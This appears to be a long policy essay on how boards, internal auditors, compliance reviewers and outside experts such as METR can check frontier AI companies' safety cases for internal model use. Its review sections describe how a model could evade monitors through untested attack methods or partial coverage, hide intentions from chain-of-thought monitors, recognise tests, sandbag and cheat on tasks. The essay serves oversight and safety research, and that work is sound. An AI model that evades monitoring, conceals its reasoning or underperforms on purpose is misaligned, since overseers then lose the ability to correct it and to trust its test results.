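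Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee in September 2026 and should be able to question such briefings closely. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also attends meetings of the company's own board but cannot vote there.

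### An auditor who works for the board

Boards in other industries have also long had to rely on managers for information about the managers' own work. One common remedy is internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks whether its controls work and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI developers. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months. The board would approve the plan and receive the findings directly, so management could not quietly drop an awkward subject.

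The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or how the company makes decisions. For coding agent M, that might mean the following.

| Subject of the audit | A question about M | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Would the company's tests reveal that M was deliberately underperforming? | Every three to six months where the risk is highest |
| The systems around it | Does the monitor run in every session, and does anybody act on its alerts? | Yearly, or more often for controls that change quickly |
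| Decision-making | Did the people who allowed wide use of M see the testers' objections? | Yearly |

Audits of the model go out of date fastest and need the scarcest skills. Audits of decision-making are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss a great deal. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents but failed to patch known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited in 2017.

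Auditing the surrounding systems may be the most valuable of these for internal use. An auditor assigned to check where Anthropic's bioweapon filters ran, rather than read the policy requiring them, would have had a good chance of noticing the gap in their coverage of contractors' chats much sooner.

After an incident, auditors could do a rapid review, which gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is quick for an audit, but a rapid review of Mythos Preview that began on the first day of internal use would have finished around the time of the public announcement or later. Continuous auditing, in which software checks the controls all the time, could keep up with a model in daily use. It would cost a lot to set up, and somebody would have to check the auditing software.

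Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed staff. The chief audit executive and a permanent team would know the company's systems and keep its secrets in-house, and outside specialists would join them for particular audits. Auditors would have tiered access, ranging from organisation charts and written policies to interviews, incident records, code and logs. In some cases only the chief audit executive might see the most sensitive material, and the specialists would work from answers that the internal team had checked.

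An internal audit team would give directors a source of information that does not report to the chief executive. The auditors would still be insiders, because they would work for the company and probably own shares in it. An auditor who came from the safety team might have to check controls they had helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. Hiring could be the biggest practical difficulty, because few people understand both auditing and the most advanced AI models.

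Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have a reason to try this kind of review. The code requires them to make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and reporting the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them choose who does this.

### Checking that the company followed its policy

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review its procedural compliance. Its policy states that the review does not assess "substantive outcomes". The policy does not specify what kind of firm should do the review, whether Anthropic will publish the findings or what happens if Anthropic fails the review.

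Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, compare six kinds of firm that could carry out such reviews. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have the most experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know frontier AI well but have less of that experience. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each have their own gaps. Homewood and colleagues therefore see advantages in pairing an accounting firm with AI experts, and offer three versions of the review.

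| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures, reports and staff interviews | Also everyday communications, system logs and tests of the models |
| Method | Grade the policy's commitments as written | Turn them into a short list of specific controls | Turn them into a detailed list of controls |
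| Publication | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish the summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to a failure | No delays | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

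Anthropic's commitment matches the two stronger versions on timing. On the other points, a minimalist review would satisfy it.

An internal check that Anthropic published in 2024 illustrates what such a review might find. In the first year of its safety policy, the company had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so the tests might have made a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic thought both lapses posed minimal risk. Any reviewer could have found the delay by checking the dates, but finding the missing techniques required someone who knew how to test models.

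Compliance reviews can also give the board information it would not otherwise get. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. But others may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a bad result could reduce the value of their shares.

### How an unsound safety case can pass

Suppose a company's policy requires it to keep M's safety case accurate. Homewood and colleagues give five sample controls for this objective, and the reviewer marks each one yes or no:

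- two team members are responsible for watching over the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat model every quarter
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release

The company has done all five. The reviewer checks the names, documents and dates, and correctly reports full compliance.

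Now suppose M's safety case argues that sabotage would probably fail because the monitor caught 95 out of 100 planted attacks. Staff designed all 100 attacks around methods they already knew. There is another method, which nobody at the company has tried, and the monitor catches it only 10% of the time. If M used this method for half of its attempts, the monitor would catch

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525,

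or about 53% of them. If M had worked out which method was safer and always used it, the figure would be 10%. The safety case is badly wrong, but every answer in the compliance review is still yes.

These numbers are invented, but METR's red-teamer found a similar weakness in Anthropic's monitor for Mythos Preview by attacking it. Checking whether the company had held its quarterly meetings would not have revealed the weakness.

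The company could improve its controls by requiring someone outside the monitoring team to attack the monitor before staff use each new model, and by requiring the safety case to rely on the worst result. A compliance reviewer could check that the company had done this but could not tell whether the attacker was skilled, so a board should not take a clean compliance report as proof that a model is safe.

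### Whether directors can judge a safety case

Directors rarely have the knowledge to find a flaw like this themselves. In October 2026, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's board had one empty seat and six members: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, the head of the drug company Novartis and a venture capitalist. The trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

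People with these backgrounds can still ask useful questions, such as who on the staff disagrees most strongly with a report and what evidence would change the chief executive's mind. But they need someone who does not work for management to check the answers. They are also reviewing a colleague's decision, because Dario Amodei approves each Risk Report as chief executive and then receives it as a director, and the board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is his sister.

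Anthropic's stock market listing in November adds public shareholders' interests to those its board considers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them legal room to hold back a profitable model, whereas directors of an ordinary company might feel bound to put profits first.

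Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not ensure that they will. Anthropic has said that this form does not make directors directly accountable to the public, and it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for that reason. OpenAI's written rule is stricter. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require the company to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, so a director should not weigh lost revenue against danger.

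Anthropic's new shareholders would find it hard to vote out a cautious director, given the powers of the founders and the trust. They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' stakes. This pressure could affect decisions about internal use. Mowshowitz interprets the share-sale filing as making automated AI research the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A director who voted to keep M away from research would delay the plan that investors had just paid for. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

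The listing may also make it easier to see what the directors are approving. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions and the company to answer them, partly because securities law requires it and partly to earn investors' trust. Anthropic made one of its most important admissions about internal use in a filing for the share sale, where it said it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

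## Outside experts reviewing the company's written case

Executives and directors can ask independent experts to review the company's safety case. The best public record of such experts' findings comes from reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR reviewed all or part of five of these assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disputed part of the argument or the evidence.

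| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed | Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without any visible reasoning |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed | Tests may fail on a model that knows it is being tested, and little evidence limits what the model can do |
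| Automated research, February 2026 Risk Report (May 2026) | Risk very low | Agreed, but thought the report did not establish it | Heavy reliance on a small staff survey |
| Misalignment, August 2026 Risk Report (October 2026) | Risk low | Agreed | Methodology |
| Automated research, August 2026 Risk Report (November 2026) | Risk low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

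The first two reports were about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR broke each report into separate claims and judged whether Anthropic had given enough information for each one, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR itself agreed. It called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion, and critical if it would probably overturn that conclusion.

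This method lets a reviewer tell a company that it is probably right but has not shown why. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated 16 claims and raised significant objections to the reasoning behind three. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, finished in March 2026, rated 15 claims and raised significant objections to the reasoning behind seven. Anthropic's two reports did not make identical claims, so the comparison is rough, but the argument may be getting harder to make as models improve. METR found no critical problem in either report.

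### What outside questions changed

During the pilot, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may keep them but stop writing them down.

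Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Of the episodes in these reviews, this one best supports outside review, because Anthropic corrected a mistake about its own training only after an outsider pressed the point.

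METR had less success verifying the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen what their employer had written, but had spoken to only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR's final review listed three significant and nine minor objections to the pilot report, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier objections in the text.

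The exchange over Opus 4.6 was quicker. METR received a draft on February 11, 2026, and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also arise earlier, when a model learns from large amounts of text or from examples. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them.

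Anthropic settled some other points in private. It had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR thought the report gave too little detail about the scan. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had checked those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

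Anthropic's private answers could also make METR more cautious. Opus 4.6 had done worryingly well on a test of whether it could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This slightly eased METR's worry about the model, but it also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

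METR published reviews of both versions of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends reading the review of the first. A director might want to read both, because the first review gives a better idea of what the company's own process had missed, while the second covers the argument the company now relies on. A director who saw only the second could easily overrate the company's internal review.

METR also recommended changes to the safeguards themselves. One was to extend the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Suppose that the 10% was a random sample of sessions and that the monitor never made a mistake. It would catch a single attempt at sabotage one time in ten. If a model made ten separate attempts in different sessions, the chance of catching at least one would be

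1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

This is why the safety case for coding agent M requires monitoring in every session. METR also recommended that someone attack the monitoring to look for weaknesses, and Anthropic's April risk assessment for Mythos Preview included results from such an attack by METR's red-teamer.

### Objections that remained

Two objections remained after Anthropic's revisions, and both bear directly on internal use. The first is that a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to recognise tests and conceal its aims almost automatically, without writing out any reasoning for a monitor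 to read.

METR pressed the point harder over Opus 4.6. It expected the model to recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios and traps were artificial, so good behaviour in them proved little unless Anthropic also studied how often the model noticed and how that changed its behaviour. METR's preliminary results suggested that the older Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning switched off. METR also found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the conditions were not identical. METR at least mostly accepted 14 of the report's 15 claims. It marked itself "uncertain" about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

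The safety case for M has the same weak point, because its evidence includes tests in which M appears to have a chance to misbehave unwatched. By August, Anthropic acknowledged, as limitations of its argument, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that models might be better at acting covertly. Whether or not METR's criticism was the reason, readers of the August report can at least see the weakness.

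The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what its models could not do. For Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR noted that three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question the first time or felt pressure to change their answers, and METR could not tell how much pressure there had been.

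METR treated this as a minor issue in March. It was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of the February Risk Report that used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Its own earlier research had found that people's confidence in their answers to such surveys does not match how often they are right. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make and reached the same conclusion.

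METR raised another problem in May that became more important later. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could create much of the same danger long before that, by greatly speeding up research.

By August, the argument was about how much AI was speeding up progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and the public version of its August report put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than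 "less than two".

The public wording was accurate, but it made a close call look settled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published on the same day as its November review, gave a likely range of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to say with confidence whether the true number is above or below two. A board that received only the public version might not have realised that it had a decision to make.

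### Why METR agreed anyway

METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter as much as the agreement. In the pilot, METR relied partly on experience with previous models and on the limited abilities of Opus 4. Even if Anthropic's tests had missed something, the model probably could not have done much with it.

METR based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. It wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

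This kind of evidence does not exist for a model that only the company uses. If METR had to judge M's safety case before staff started using M, it would have no reports from customers or outside researchers, only the document, whatever the company told it in private and any tests it could run itself. A safety case no better than the February section on automated research might well fail under those conditions. METR's record of agreement therefore probably makes outside approval look easier to get than it would be for a new internal model.

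Tests are also becoming less informative. In March, METR still thought it feasible to design tests that would show the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) then ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not establish an upper limit. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to reveal much more.

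Whoever decides on internal use should therefore ask a reviewer whether the conclusion is right and whether the document alone would have convinced them. METR agreed with the conclusion of the February section, but the document alone would not have convinced it.

The second answer affects what happens after approval. Suppose executives approve M for three months, and the reviewer thinks the risk is low for reasons the safety case does not mention. The executives would not know which changes to M or its safeguards should make them withdraw the approval. METR raised a version of this problem in the pilot when it asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that a reader would know what would change the conclusion.

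Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that reviewing safety cases is the wrong priority for now because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes instead that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible.

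METR's reviews partly support this. It is hard to say what observation would prove that a risk is "low" rather than "very low", and METR complained in March that Anthropic made too few predictions that could turn out to be false. But some claims in a safety case are specific enough to check, such as how a company trained a model or how many people gave a certain answer in a survey. The pilot also suggests that reviewing a case can lead to new evidence, since METR discovered the problem with the chain of thought by checking assumptions that Anthropic's argument depended on.

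### The reviews came after the models

All five reviews came after staff or customers had started using the models in question.

| Review | When Anthropic shared or published the report | When METR finished or published its review | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | August 20, 2025 (draft) | October 28, 2025 | Anthropic had deployed the models by the summer |
| Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 (draft) | March 4, 2026 | The public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks |
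| Automated research, first report | February 2026 | May 8, 2026 | Staff had used the stronger Mythos Preview for ten weeks |
| Misalignment, August report | August 14, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | METR had already assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated research, August report | August 14, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | Almost four months had passed since July 15, the date up to which the report covered models |

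METR could therefore influence the next report, the safeguards or future models, but not the original decision to use the model. In May, it was reviewing an argument about Opus 4.6 and weaker models while Anthropic's staff had a considerably stronger model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated four days after the November review.

The October review was also limited in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had by then raised its own estimate of this risk from very low to low, so METR was agreeing with a less reassuring conclusion than before.

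Outsiders can work faster when a company involves them earlier. METR did some testing of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 before their release. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR made a preliminary assessment of the model's research abilities and did not review a full safety case. Staff can also start using a model long before its public release, but a company could give a reviewer the same access, plus a draft safety case, before it allowed wide internal use.

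### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has "significantly redacted" the report. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and so counts as highly capable. The board, the trust and the two executives can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

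A compulsory review can end 37 days after the board receives the report, with up to a week to hand the report over and 30 days for comments. Staff used Mythos Preview for slightly longer than that before the public heard of it. The deadline seems realistic for a reviewer who already knows the company. METR took 21 days to get from the first draft on Opus 4.6 to its updated review, though the pilot took 69 days.

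By December 2026, Anthropic had told investors that the company had met the threshold for automated AI research, but it still placed Mythos 5.2 below that threshold. The review requirement refers to the model, so on a literal reading Mythos 5.2 still did not meet the capability condition.

METR's reviews of earlier reports were voluntary. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. In both 2026 Risk Reports, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the relevant threshold. METR found in November that the July models might have crossed it, but this did not make a review compulsory, because the policy leaves the judgement to Anthropic. The public learned of METR's doubt only because Anthropic had invited a review that the policy did not require.

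The redaction condition has a sensible purpose, since anybody can criticise an argument that a company publishes nearly in full, and a special reviewer may then seem unnecessary. However, METR's experience suggests that redactions are a poor guide to where the problems are. METR considered the redactions in the pilot report relatively small, and the redacted parts of the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. Questions about the company's training revealed the pressure on the chain of thought, which a member of the public could not have found by reading an unredacted report. A report on a highly capable model could therefore avoid compulsory review because it had few redactions, and still rest on a mistake that only an outsider with the right to ask questions would discover.

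Anthropic may rely less on this rule in the future. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A reviewer already working inside the company would not have to wait for a finished report, but the policy's two conditions still determine when Anthropic must have its written case reviewed.

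### What other companies have allowed

OpenAI allowed something similar before it released GPT-5 in 2025. METR tested the model, and OpenAI answered an assurance checklist like the one METR later used with Anthropic. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test and monitoring results were not misleading. In this case METR made the argument about risk and OpenAI supplied facts to support it, whereas Anthropic made its own argument and METR looked for faults.

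METR (2025) also lists a review of OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss. That came closer to reviewing a company's own reasoning, but it concerned models that anybody can download and run, which raise different problems from models that a company keeps internal.

In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot assessment of rogue deployments, which dealt directly with internal use. METR again wrote its own assessment rather than reviewing safety cases by the companies. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming was more like METR's reviews of Anthropic, because it examined the company's own written argument.

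More companies may soon have outside reviewers. Anthropic notes that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. To get reviews like METR's, these companies would also have to explain in writing why they think their internal use of AI is safe and let the reviewers question the staff who wrote the explanation.

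## What expertise a reviewer needs

An outside review is of little use if the reviewers cannot recognise a bad argument. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, published in April 2026, illustrates the expertise needed. The safety case concerned internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The review team included people who knew how to evaluate AI models and people who knew how safety arguments work in older industries.

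### DeepMind's argument

It is very hard to prove that a model has no hidden goals. DeepMind argued instead that Gemini could not do severe harm even if it had them. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm inside the company, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing about its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge.
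2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to dispute at least one of them. DeepMind supported the first with an analogy to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it.

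DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to hide evidence of its actions, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would not detect it. In most of the awareness tests, the model had to infer that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. Gemini generally did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed most of the awareness tests.

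### How Assurance 2.0 works

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed partly because they had seen traditional safety cases work poorly for systems that rely on machine learning. Bloomfield also co-wrote the DeepMind review, so it is not an independent test of the method.

The safety case for coding agent M can show how the method works.

1. **State a claim that is either true or false.** For example, "M's monitor will expose most attempts at sabotage."
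2. **Break it into smaller claims that together guarantee it.** The monitor runs in every session, it flags most sabotage, and somebody acts on the flags. A further "side claim" says that nothing else could go wrong, and this needs evidence too.
3. **Weigh the evidence for each claim.** Good evidence is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.
4. **Look for "defeaters", or reasons for doubt.** An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, perhaps because staff tested the monitor on an older model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of sabotage that the monitor missed.
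5. **Resolve each defeater.** The company can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Somebody must examine any doubts that remain and make a conscious decision to accept them.

A safety case succeeds if a thorough search leaves no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. Critics can also write a counter-case, which argues that the original claim is false or unproven and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

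For the third step, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a formula for the weight of a piece of evidence:

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A weight near zero means the evidence barely helps decide whether the claim is true.

Suppose M behaves well in a test where it seems to be unwatched, and the company offers this as evidence that M is not inclined to sabotage. Suppose also that a well-meaning M would pass 98% of the time. If a hostile M would pass only 30% of the time, the weight is 0.68 / 1.28 ≈ 0.53. If a hostile M would usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the weight is 0.08 / 1.88 ≈ 0.04, and the test provides almost no evidence.

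A safety engineer would know to ask how often a hostile model would pass the tests, but only someone with experience testing models could say whether the answer is closer to 30% or 90%.

These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. The DeepMind reviewers tried weighing evidence this way and found that it made them think harder, but the results were not directly useful.

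### What the reviewers found

Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise hardly involved.

The reviewers' first concern was that DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than its reasoning, which covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Chrome.

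The reviewers then looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single bad change had passed the ordinary checks. A model allowed to make such changes might also be able to cause severe harm without stealth.

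The CrowdStrike failure is a better example than Knight Capital's loss, which was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

A model may also learn about its circumstances from prompts, stored memory and tools, and it can split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. The reviewers mapped the whole system as eleven components, including the tools, the monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind's tests of situational awareness and stealth had mainly examined one component, the language model.

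The tests had problems too. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which was weak evidence against the claim. DeepMind also could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

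*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* concludes that the tests support narrow claims better than the broad ones DeepMind needed.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably find and remove hidden restrictions in DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
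| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

This makes the safety case much less useful for a decision about internal use. An executive needs to know what Gemini could do with Google's tools and permissions, but the tests mostly show what it did in a few artificial settings. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either limit its main claim to scheming in a specified setting or add arguments about other routes to harm.

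The reviewers also thought the case needed a clearer expiry date. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors to the model for four months. But developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, so ordinary product improvements could invalidate the argument. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when staff should stop relying on the case.

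### Advice for the next review

Several of the reviewers' recommendations to companies would have saved them a lot of guesswork:

- say which decision the safety case supports
- describe the whole system, who will use it and what it can access
- explain how each test worked and what staff did to prevent deliberate underperformance
- provide examples of the model's work, including failures, and of what the monitors flagged
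- name the changes to the model or its use that would invalidate the case

They also recommend naming the company as the author, rather than individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive harsh criticism.

Reviewers should try to prove that the system is unsafe. They should work out their own routes to harm before reading the company's list, so that it does not limit their thinking. They should also talk with the company about problems as they go. With closer contact, the DeepMind team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the details.

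### Two kinds of expertise

The review drew on knowledge of AI models, including how tests of them can mislead, and of how safety arguments fail. An expert in only one of these areas could easily have missed something important.

A safety engineer who had never tested a language model might have accepted the eleven awareness tests as eleven separate pieces of evidence. People who work with AI agents know that a model can fail such a task because it stops too early or uses its tools badly, even if it understands its circumstances. METR needed similar knowledge to find the faults in Anthropic's staff survey.

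An evaluation specialist might have spent months improving the stealth tests, but even perfect tests would not make the argument sound if a model could cause severe harm without stealth. Safety engineers study accidents like the CrowdStrike failure, so they are more likely to question whether severe harm requires stealth.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by safety specialists at the University of York, contains an example of each blind spot. It criticises a safety case template from AISI researchers in which the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The paper also mentions research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that a developer might accept the remaining risk. An evaluation specialist would first want to know whether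 the rate fell because the models had become better at recognising the tests.

The DeepMind reviewers also have some evidence that expertise helps. Each of them first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, and those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance noticed more. The team's pooled notes already contained many of the problems in the final review.

This suggests that choosing the right readers may matter more than choosing the right method, but the evidence is one small team's account of itself, and the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. The later work was still valuable, because a company can dismiss a vague doubt more easily than one backed by a worked-out argument and a real accident.

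Some safety cases require additional knowledge. A reviewer of an argument about biological weapons needs to understand biology, and M's reviewers would need someone who knows computer security.

### Who has both kinds

Company staff know the models best and can be good critics of their own work. Outside reviewers listed 20 defeaters in DeepMind's argument, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out. DeepMind's ten were mostly about weaknesses in the tests and the difficulty of overseeing AI as closely as people. The ten that the reviewers added included the overly broad headline claim and the help a model could get from its surroundings. DeepMind's staff seem to have been better at finding weaknesses in their evidence than in the structure of their argument.

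METR is strongest on evaluation, but its claim-by-claim reviews of Anthropic show that it can also analyze an argument critically. METR says its hires between March and June 2026 included researchers, infrastructure contractors, and operations and policy staff. A few people who have reviewed safety cases for nuclear plants or aircraft would complement its staff well.

By contrast, academic safety engineers, such as those at York and at City St George's in London, know how to examine a safety argument but would need help to judge whether a model had deliberately failed a test. The same is true of specialist consultancies such as Adelard, where Bloomfield worked when the Assurance 2.0 paper came out.

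AISI may come closest to having both kinds of expertise in one organisation, because it tests frontier models and researches safety cases. The York criticism suggests it could still benefit from more help from safety engineers.

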